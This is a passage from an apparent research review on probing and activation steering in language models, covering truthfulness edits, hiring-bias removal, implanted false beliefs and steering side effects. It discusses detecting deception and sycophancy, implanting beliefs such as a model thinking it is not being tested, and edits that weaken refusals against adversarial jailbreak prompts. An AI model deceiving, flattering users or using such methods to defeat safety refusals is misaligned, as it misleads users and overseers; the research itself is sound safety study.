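Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared two behaviours of Gemma 2-2B, a small chat model. The first was formatting. When asked for JSON, a common data format, the model always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. The researchers subtracted the code mark's row in the model's output matrix from the row for an opening brace, and added the resulting direction to the hidden states in the last six layers. This removed the marks from every answer and left the content correct, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. The same direction separated wrapped from unwrapped outputs almost perfectly.

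The second behaviour was making up facts. The researchers asked 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model invented an answer to about 70 percent of questions about fictitious things. The mean difference separated the two groups perfectly as well, but adding it made refusals rarer. (The probe may be reading how familiar a name is, since the model's internal signal also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.)

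Galeone and colleagues summarise the gap with the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They built a "refusal" direction from the output-matrix rows for words that open refusals, and a "detection" direction from the rows for words that open cautious answers. The cosine between them was 0.12. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models and was the same before and after chat training. They take this as a sign that the gap is a stable feature of language models.

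A simpler explanation is that the two word lists overlap. Both directions add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the rows for different words were equally long and at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The overlap doesn't affect the comparison between the refusal direction and the mean difference, where the cosine was −0.06, close to what chance would produce.

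Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that neither number predicts whether steering will work. The detection direction lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70 to 40 percent despite its low cosine with the refusal direction. For formatting, the behaviour they could control completely, a direction computed from the hidden states was almost at right angles to the one that worked. They propose testing instead whether the direction that steers a behaviour can also be used to detect it. The formatting direction passes, while the refusal direction separates real from fictitious things with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

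They also tried to narrow the gap by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for subtler inventions, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. But this test compared the rotated direction only with the unedited model, not with the unrotated direction. In an earlier comparison on 20 fictitious items, every angle tested from 0 (no rotation) to 90 degrees produced refusal rates between 80 and 90 percent, so it is unclear whether the rotation helped.

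### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

In Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio tested three properties more directly relevant to safety: whether the assistant is deceptive, whether it is sycophantic (agrees with a user's false belief), and whether a situation has high stakes. They compared the mean difference with logistic regression and with an "attention probe", a form of logistic regression that learns which tokens to weight most.

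They measured steering in two ways. For the readout, they edited the model's hidden states on a transcript that lacked the behaviour, then asked the model whether the behaviour was present. A shift of 0 means the edit did nothing, and a shift of 1 means it changed the answer as much as a real example would. For the second, the model wrote a reply while being steered, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly the reply showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10. A steering strength of 1 moves the average state without the behaviour to the average state with it. The table gives results on data unlike the training data, though the sycophancy test data differed only in subject matter.

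| Property | Best probe (AUROC) | Readout shift at strength 2 | Rating of written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (role-play) | Logistic regression (0.706) | Mean difference 0.35, attention probe 0.21 | Moved by at most 1.3 from 6.7 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression (0.774) | Mean difference 1.34, attention probe 0.68, logistic regression 0.32 | Rose from 1.67 to at most 2.38 |
| Sycophancy (arithmetic) | Mean difference at the last token (0.879) | Attention probe 0.77, logistic regression near 0 | Rose from about 1 to 9.42 with the mean difference at strength 1 |

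Deception and high stakes fit the usual pattern, in which logistic regression reads best and the mean difference steers best, but sycophancy reverses it. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their data caused the reversal. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference, while the attention probe can learn to focus on that word. Bajwa and Poesio also never steered with the last-token mean difference, which read sycophancy best, so the experiment can't establish whether the best reader would also have been the best steering direction.

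The written replies complicate all three results. On role-play and on real conversations about high-stakes situations, no direction changed the replies much, even where the readout moved by more than the full gap between real examples. On sycophancy, the mean difference at strength 1 produced highly sycophantic but fairly incoherent replies (rated 4.17 out of 10 for coherence), while the readout moved in the opposite direction, to −0.92. The mean difference steered sycophancy most when judged by the replies, so the reversal disappears on that measure.

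Each rating averages only 24 replies, and nobody checked the judge against human raters, but the disagreement between the two measures is still too large to ignore. A developer who wants to change a model's behavior needs to measure that behavior, because changing how the model classifies a transcript may not change how it acts.

### Unused property or failed edit

A researcher has to rule out several other explanations, each with its own control, before concluding from an unchanged output that a model does not use a property.

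| Possible reason for no effect | Control |
|---|---|
| The edit was too weak | Try several strengths and check that the edit changes the text more than random directions of equal size |
| The direction or layer was wrong | Transplant whole hidden states from a run in which the property has the other value |
| Later layers rebuilt the property | Train a new probe on the layers after the edit |
| The measurement was too coarse | Check that it detects differences of the expected size between unedited outputs |
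| The edit never took place | Count how often it ran |

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, report a property that probes can read but the model apparently doesn't use. They trained probes for six aspects of how a prompt frames a task, such as whether someone will grade the answer, how much effort the task calls for and how expert the audience is. The probes were 99 to 100 percent accurate in Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Steering towards less effort shortened the smaller model's answers by 28 percent and raised its accuracy on maths problems from 81 to 88 percent. Steering audience expertise had almost no effect, and Li and colleagues call such states "read-only".

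This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Sadeghi and Becker tried only one strength in each direction, with a vector of length 1. The relative strength of that push varied widely between models, because hidden states in the edited layers had a typical length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma. The test questions were school maths problems, where the intended audience may make little difference to the answer. A prompt that asks for an explanation for a five-year-old surely changes what a large model writes, so it is more likely that this edit missed whatever the model uses. Their probe for being graded also steered the wrong way in two models, making answers more casual instead of more exam-like.

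In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, the finding that people take more risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. In Gemma 3 4B, a mean-difference vector from 756 pairs of prompts separated settled from paper outcomes, including on new prompts. Adding it at five strengths, one of them in the opposite direction, left the median bet and the median risk choice unchanged. The mean bet, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they added or subtracted the vector.

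They also ran a positive control, asking the model directly whether an outcome was settled. Steering raised the share of "realized" answers from 14 to 20 percent, and steering the other way lowered it to 12 percent. The direction therefore had a weak effect on the concept. But the unedited model was right only 52 percent of the time, little better than guessing, so the control was a poor test of the edit. Many steered answers also broke the required format. The experiment suggests that this edit does not control risk-taking, but it does not settle whether Gemma uses the distinction between settled and unsettled outcomes.

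An edit can appear to fail when the fault lies in how its effect was measured. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, steered two kinds of empathy in the replies of three chat models: warmth towards the other person and understanding of their situation. Probes could detect both. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction for warmth raised an automatic warmth score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, about 26 percent of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. Twelve random directions of the same size had an average effect of 0.016 in Qwen, so the effect of the warmth direction on the score is real but partial. In the other two models, the gain was 8 and 4 percent of that gap.

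Adding the direction for understanding changed the text considerably but left the score for understanding unchanged. Jisun then tested the scoring method on 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how well they showed understanding of the person. The method could not reliably distinguish the two replies in a pair. The unchanged score is therefore no evidence that the edit failed, and Jisun calls the effect "unmeasurable" instead of absent.

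The most complete set of controls comes from *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026), which studied a very small model, with 25.7 million parameters, trained to answer questions about cause and effect. When a hidden common cause made the evidence misleading, the model followed the correlation, although probes could read the true causal structure. Xun first transplanted whole hidden states from counterpart runs without this error. Transplanting them at the tokens that hold the evidence, in two middle layers, moved the answers 89 percent of the way to the intended behaviour. Only 48 of 608 cases met the conditions for the test, but in those the transplant ruled out a wrong location as the reason for later failures.

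Steering at that location worked only partly. Xun added the difference between the average hidden states of the two runs, recomputed for each case. The model's average bias towards the misleading answer fell from 0.38 to 0.31 at half strength and 0.26 at full strength, far from the target of 0.08. Xun concludes that no linear direction at this location can reach the target. Two strengths are too few to establish a limit on the effect, but steering harder would have done harm, because the model's response to the true causal effect had already fallen from 0.82 to 0.57, where 1 is ideal. The transplant replaced each token's state separately, while the steering vector was an average over tokens, so information that differs from token to token would survive only the transplant.

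An earlier version of the experiment had failed for a more basic reason. Xun had used a probe to decide when to steer, with a threshold that produced no false alarms on the validation data. On new data, the probe triggered the edit in about 7 percent of the answers that didn't need it and in none of the 2,400 that did. The model made its usual errors on those 2,400 without being steered, but Xun at first blamed them on the steering and found the mistake only by checking the record of each answer.

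## Experiments that edit beliefs and remove unwanted traits

Researchers have tried to make models more truthful, to stop them from favouring job applicants of one race or gender, and to replace their beliefs with false ones. Editing hidden states worked best on hiring bias. It also made models more truthful, though one model improved more from examples of truthful answers in its prompt than from editing. Training on new text changed beliefs most deeply. This is not causal probing, although probes helped to evaluate the result.

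### Truthfulness

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes an early edit for truthfulness. LLaMA-7B often gave false answers to TruthfulQA questions, even though probes could distinguish true answers from false ones inside the model. The researchers tried to close this gap by editing attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Each head produces a short list of numbers, which the layer converts and adds to the hidden state.

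1. Join each question to each of its true and false answers, run the model on the 5,918 resulting texts, and save every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe for each head to tell true answers from false ones, and rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out texts.
3. For the 48 best heads, compute the mean difference between true and false answers.
4. While the model writes an answer, add this direction to the output of each chosen head at every token.

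The probe on the best head was right 83.3 percent of the time, while probes on many other heads did no better than guessing. The strength setting, α, is the number of standard deviations by which the edit shifts a head's outputs along the direction. If the standard deviation is 0.2, α = 15 shifts them by 3. The best values of α were 15 and 20, which push the chosen heads' outputs far outside their usual range in that direction.

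A model can be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of answers judged true by the share judged informative. The edits used 5 percent of the questions for LLaMA and half for Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built from LLaMA-7B.

| Model and method | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Correct in multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
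| LLaMA-7B, edited | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples and edit | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca, edited | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna, edited | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 |

The edit doubled Alpaca's score. On LLaMA, putting examples in the prompt worked better than the edit, and combining the two added only 2 points. The edit also hardly changed which of the listed answers LLaMA gave the highest probability. Part of the gain in truthfulness came with a loss of content. In Vicuna, the share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the first column by the second, fell from about 93 to 84 percent.

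The probes were more useful for choosing heads than for choosing a direction. In a test with half of the questions, the main score was 42.3 when Li and colleagues edited the 48 heads with the best probes and 35.4 when they edited every head. Steering the same 48 heads along the probes' weights instead of the mean difference gave 34.8, little better than random directions (31.2) or no edit (30.5). This agrees with what Sadeghi and Becker later found in newer models. But steering along the mean difference also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more, so this comparison, unlike theirs, did not hold side effects equal.

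Li and colleagues also applied the edit unchanged to three other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU, a broad exam. In all three tests the model only had to rank given answers, so they can't show whether the edit makes a model write more truthfully outside TruthfulQA.

In Sadeghi and Becker's trivia experiment, steering towards "unknown" had little effect on wrong answers that the models kept repeating. Such an edit may therefore do little about a false belief that a model holds firmly.

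### Bias in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which applicants to interview. They changed the names on real résumés so that the same résumé seemed to come from a black or a white applicant, or from a man or a woman. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With short, simple prompts, this instruction kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

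Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap in Mistral Small 24B, averaged over the four wordings, rose from 2 to 11 points. Gaps in interview rates reached 15 points for some combinations of model, details and wording. The gaps always favoured black and female applicants, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity from the company's description. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

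The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

The edit that Karvonen and Marks used is a variant of concept removal called affine concept editing. From a separate set of artificial scenarios, they computed the mean difference for race and for gender at every layer. They divided each number in it by that number's standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The edit moves every hidden state to this midpoint:

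h′ = h − (u · h − b)u

Suppose u · h averages 5 for one group and 1 for the other. The midpoint edit sets u · h to 3 in every state. Simple removal would set it to 0, a value typical of neither group. That may explain why simple removal left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, while the midpoint edit worked. Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit at every token in every layer, once for race and once for gender.

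After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The prompts still included the instructions against discrimination, so the comparison is between prompting with the edit and prompting alone.

In the most persuasive test, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically black colleges. The edit removed most of this gap too, although its directions came from scenarios that signalled race through names or stated it outright. The direction for race therefore covers more than names. The result is also evidence that the unedited models were inferring race from the college, though a college's name can signal other things, such as prestige.

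The loss in ability depended on the model. Scores on MMLU fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

The edit does not meet the condition for linear erasure, because after dividing by the standard deviations, u no longer points along the difference between the group averages. In the earlier example, the averages differed by (3, 4) and the two numbers had variances of 20 and 5. This edit would leave a difference of (1.32, −0.49), which a new linear probe could use to tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks judged the edit by the models' decisions. It might have scored poorly for completeness on a validation probe, even though the bias had nearly disappeared.

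The edited model could also favour black applicants on some résumés and white applicants on others, and the average gap would still be close to zero. The experiments covered two races and two genders, and used résumés from information technology without job descriptions. The edit requires access to hidden states, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on the commercial models.

### Implanting false beliefs

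Developers may have good reasons to make a model believe something false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible errors and making a model believe it is not being tested when it is. Both uses fail if the model only pretends to believe the falsehood.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B.

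- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- **Direct weight edits.** A method called AlphaEdit treats a matrix in one layer as a lookup table and changes what it returns for a given subject.
- **Training on synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that assumed the fact was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

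These experiments use weight edits or training to change the model itself, rather than its hidden states during a run, and no probe guides the change, so they are not causal probing. They are relevant here because Slocum and colleagues used probes to evaluate the result, and because a belief implanted by editing hidden states would have to pass the same behavioural tests.

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but was not stated, such as writing code for a smart oven, advising a commercial bakery on safety or estimating its maintenance budget. Prompted and trained models mostly used the false facts in such tasks, except for the very implausible ones.

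AlphaEdit mostly failed. It replaces one short phrase with another ("350°F" with "450°F"), but the facts in this study were detailed stories, so the researchers had to break them up into single sentences. Adding more rewrites of each sentence did not consistently help.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would keep a false fact when challenged, comparing models given the fact in a prompt with models trained on it. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text based on the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Trained models usually kept the fact and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, whereas prompted models often gave it up. Trained models were less likely to keep a fact that contradicted basic knowledge. One model trained on a false law of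 gravity used the law to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens under instructions to look for contradictions did little to weaken Qwen3-32B's implanted beliefs. When every training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, only the most implausible facts became harder to implant. By contrast, a model trained on chats with an instruction to pretend that the facts were true no longer asserted them once the instruction was removed.

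### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

AlphaEdit picks the layer to edit by causal tracing, which measures where a model carries a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this is a good way to choose the layer. Like causal probing, causal tracing changes a model's internal states and watches the output, but it does not need a probe. Causal tracing has three steps, shown here for the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

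1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal states. In the example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the saved feed-forward outputs at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

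Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best at the layers where tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then edited each fact at nine different layers with ROME, a method that rewrites one feed-forward matrix. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

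These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

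Information about a fact may build up over many layers, so that a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit is only weak evidence that the model normally stores the fact in that layer, and an auditor shouldn't rely on it to locate the fact. A developer who only wants to change the fact would do better to try several layers than to rely on causal tracing to choose one.

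Locating information can still help with editing, since choosing heads by probe accuracy helped Li and colleagues. But they compared this with editing all heads or picking out individual numbers, and a comparison with 48 heads chosen at random would be a stricter test. Hase and colleagues studied short factual prompts in English and two models that are small by current standards.

### When truth probes and behaviour disagree

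Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on general-knowledge statements and applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a fact as implanted if the probe classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. Facts implanted by prompting and by training both passed this test, except for the most implausible ones. For prompted facts, this conflicts with the behavioural results, because the model often abandoned these facts when challenged.

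Part of the conflict arises because the researchers took the probe reading in an ordinary conversation but measured the behaviour in a hostile one. When they told the model to question its beliefs and probed it again, the readings fell more for prompted facts than for trained facts. A probe reading may therefore show what the model treats as true in the current context, not what it will believe in other contexts.

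The probe may also be detecting something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if the model answers truthfully in all of a probe's training examples, the correct answer always matches the model's own answer, so nobody can tell which of the two the probe has learned to detect. In the paper's experiments, such probes read the truth correctly in the middle layers and gave inverted readings only in later ones. An inverted reading alone is therefore not evidence that the model has lost the true fact.

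Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, using 20 false and 20 true facts they had implanted in Llama 3.1 8B and 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probe detected most of the false facts. It missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that date. Trained models also defended these kinds of facts well.

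If this probe detects a fact, that does not prove the model disbelieves it. The probe relied partly on how normal or surprising a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared probe readings with behaviour in models that play historical figures, such as Darwin asserting that light travels through an ether. They trained some models on 300 answers in character and others with "character training", which starts from a written description of the character and also teaches the model to describe itself as that character. For comparison, they included a model with emergent misalignment, which behaves badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The probe's scale runs from 0 for the average false statement to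 1 for the average true one. The figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift in probe reading of false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in related reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe and behavioural results agree in the first row, where the model plays a part convincingly but gives up its claims when challenged. They agree less well on character training, which made the model defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did but shifted the probe reading less than half as much. The last row is not strictly comparable, because its probe figure covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities, while its behavioural figures cover 13 categories of statement.

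Prompting a model to play a character also had little effect on the probe readings, although the prompts in Slocum and colleagues' study had reversed them. This is probably because a character prompt describes a person and an era, while the prompts in that study contained arguments for one particular fact.

Sutradhar and Roger found the opposite mismatch, in which the internal evidence looked better than the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. A marked field before each document stated its fact, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the field contained. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the field or the prompt rose from 9 percent in the original model to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts. The original model went along with the facts in more than 9 percent of its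 answers, but it usually named the prompt as its source.

The researchers used a "Jacobian lens", which translates a middle layer's hidden state into words, instead of training a probe. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the translations. Many such words appeared when the original model dealt with a false fact. In the trained model, they appeared no more often than for true facts, yet this model gave up the new facts under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

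In these studies, internal readings and behaviour agreed best for plausible facts implanted through documents and for shallow role-play. Facts supplied in a prompt or a marked field produced internal readings like those of beliefs but were easier to dislodge. Character training produced firm behaviour with only a small change in the probe reading. A truth probe therefore can't replace challenging the belief directly. Training on synthetic documents doesn't avoid this problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether such training has implanted a belief takes essentially the same methods as finding out what any other model believes.

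Behavioural tests also lose value if developers train models to pass them. Sutradhar and Roger added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded the model for acting on a fact without mentioning where it came from. Scores rose on several tests, but the researchers warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the source.

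## Experiments on the side effects of steering

An edit that makes a model more truthful or less biased can also have unwanted side effects, and whether researchers notice them depends on what they test. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found that steered models kept their general abilities and still mostly refused plainly harmful requests, but became easier to trick into answering them.

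### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity is how far steering leaves behaviour other than the target unchanged. Goyal and Daumé divide it into three kinds.

- General specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and arithmetic.
- Control specificity: behaviour closely related to the target stays as it was. A model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
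- Robust specificity: that related behaviour also survives a distribution shift, for example when someone words a harmful request so as to get past the model's refusals.

Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier papers on steering. Most had tested fluency or general abilities, two had tested related behaviour at least in part, and none had tested it under a distribution shift.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker defences

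Chat models often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to comply with such requests. They compared five methods. The first four were the mean difference, the weights of a linear probe, and two vectors trained partly or wholly to make the desired replies more likely. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, was designed to protect true refusals. It computes one direction for needless refusals and another for true refusals, subtracts part of their overlap from the first, and removes the resulting direction from the hidden states.

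The other four methods also had some protection, because their training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, and Goyal and Daumé chose the strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. For the adversarial test, they placed each of 25 texts designed to defeat refusals before each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 prompts. Safety is 1 minus the harmfulness score that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, gave the replies. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

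| Measure | Unsteered | Change with linear probe | Change with partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless requests | 0.84 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Compliance on a harder, unfamiliar set | 0.43 | +0.32 | +0.57 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.45 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | 0.97 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Safety on adversarial prompts | 0.55 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

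With the linear probe, safety on adversarial prompts fell from 0.55 to 0.25, which Goyal and Daumé report as a 55 percent drop relative to the baseline. Partial orthogonalisation protected refusals of plain harmful requests, lowering safety there by at most 0.03 in any of the four models. But it lowered safety on adversarial prompts in all four, by 0.09 to 0.25. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it did slightly worse on these prompts than the linear probe.

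Safety on adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 0.05 to 0.30. Adding refusals to the training examples did not reliably help. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the linear probe trained without refusals lowered safety by 0.01 on plain requests and 0.27 on adversarial ones, slightly less than when refusals were included.

Steering mostly preserved the models' general abilities. The only statistically significant losses came from one of the trained vectors in Qwen-2.5-7B, which lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33.

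### Why disguised requests get through

Goyal and Daumé compared the hidden states at the last token of different kinds of request, along the two directions in which these states vary most. Adversarial text moved the states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer requests with states near the harmless ones therefore also affects harmful requests disguised by adversarial text.

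Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is below zero (the figures are invented). A plain harmful request scores −5, a disguised one scores −1, and a harmless request that the model needlessly refuses also scores −1. An edit that adds 2 to every score makes the model answer the harmless request, as intended, but also the disguised one. The model still refuses the plain harmful request, which now scores −3, so a test using only plain harmful requests would not reveal the problem. Changing the size of the edit would not help, because the harmless and disguised requests have the same score.

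This explanation is plausible, but Goyal and Daumé did not test it with a further edit, and a two-dimensional plot can hide a direction that separates the groups. The explanation also fits poorly with one of their results. A trained vector lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety on adversarial prompts by 0.19 but made it refuse more of the harder set of harmless requests, whereas a general push towards compliance should have made it refuse fewer.

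A high selectivity score would not have revealed the problem, because it measures only the properties the researchers chose, usually on inputs like those used to train the validation probes. For example, they could train a probe to recognise harmful requests and find that steering hardly changed its output on undisguised ones. Adding adversarial prompts to the test might not help either. If the probe classifies a disguised request as harmless before steering, its output may stay the same afterwards, even though the model goes from refusing the request to answering it.

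Goyal and Daumé found a similar failure when they steered models to rely on a supplied text even where it contradicted what they had learned in training. Steering with the linear probe raised the share of answers in which Llama-3.1-8B followed the text from 35 to 52 percent, and hardly changed its accuracy without any text (from 49 to 48 percent). But when the text was irrelevant (for example, if it named the 1996 winner of a basketball championship and the question asked about 1994), accuracy fell from 46 to 21 percent. Accuracy with irrelevant texts fell in all 20 combinations of method and model.

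This may be too much of the intended effect rather than a separate side effect, since none of the training examples included a text that the model should ignore. Adding such texts might help. For refusals, adding adversarial prompts might help too, but Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known attacks may not protect a model from new ones.

### Which other behaviours change

Recent benchmarks test for a wider range of side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Reasoning changed little, by less than 2 percentage points on average for every target. The models' social behaviours, such as flattering the user or describing themselves as human, were the most vulnerable, with a 76 percent decline in the worst case. Steering against hallucination also shifted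 political views, by as much as 25 percent to the right in one case and 28 percent to the left in another. The refusal experiments deliberately removed refusals, as an attacker would, so they are weaker evidence about edits a developer might want.

A stable score on an ability test is little reassurance about safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a method that adds the vector for an unwanted trait while a model trains on new data, then removes it before use. The aim is to keep training from writing the trait into the model's weights. Using the hallucination vector cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 61 to 22 percent, and on Qwen2.5-7B from 72 to 4 percent. Scores on MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points. This side effect was welcome, but part of it may only have undone damage, since training on the hallucination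 data seems to have weakened refusals.

For sycophancy, results on the safety benchmarks were mixed. In Llama, the success rate of attacks rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent on one benchmark, while compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be noise.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in three models and measured how steering each one affected a list of 67 behaviours. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 4. Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. About 64 percent of the variation followed one pattern, in which many edits made replies either more elaborate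 or more terse and other behaviours changed along with the level of detail.

The side effects between two behaviours were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector a developer adds. Developers sometimes check whether a vector is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, but Ong and colleagues found that passing this check was no evidence that an edit would leave refusals unchanged.

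They had more success with probes. They used unsteered text to fit a matrix W, which predicts a later layer's hidden state from the hidden state at the layer to be edited, and to train a linear probe r for each behaviour at that later layer. The predicted side effect of a steering vector v is r · Wv. Among the strongest tenth of predictions, the sign was right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign.

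This is accurate enough to help a developer decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests. The scores also warrant caution, because blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only 4 of the 15 main behaviours.

### Variation between inputs

Steering can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. If half of the inputs move by +3 and the other half by −1, the average is +1. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were early to show that this happens often. They steered two chat models with the mean difference on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how each model's preference for the target answer changed. On several sets, the preference moved the wrong way for almost half of the questions.

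Some of the variation was unrelated to the target behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer labels in the training examples, but some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A" and others when it was "B". Vectors usually still worked after the researchers added new instructions to the prompt, though less well on average. They transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient for a developer who wants to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

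These experiments tested older models choosing between two answers, so the exact proportions may not hold for current models writing freely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two warning signs that a developer can check for before steering. Vectors were less reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in different directions, and when the model's states with and without the behaviour were poorly separated.

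### Side effects across languages

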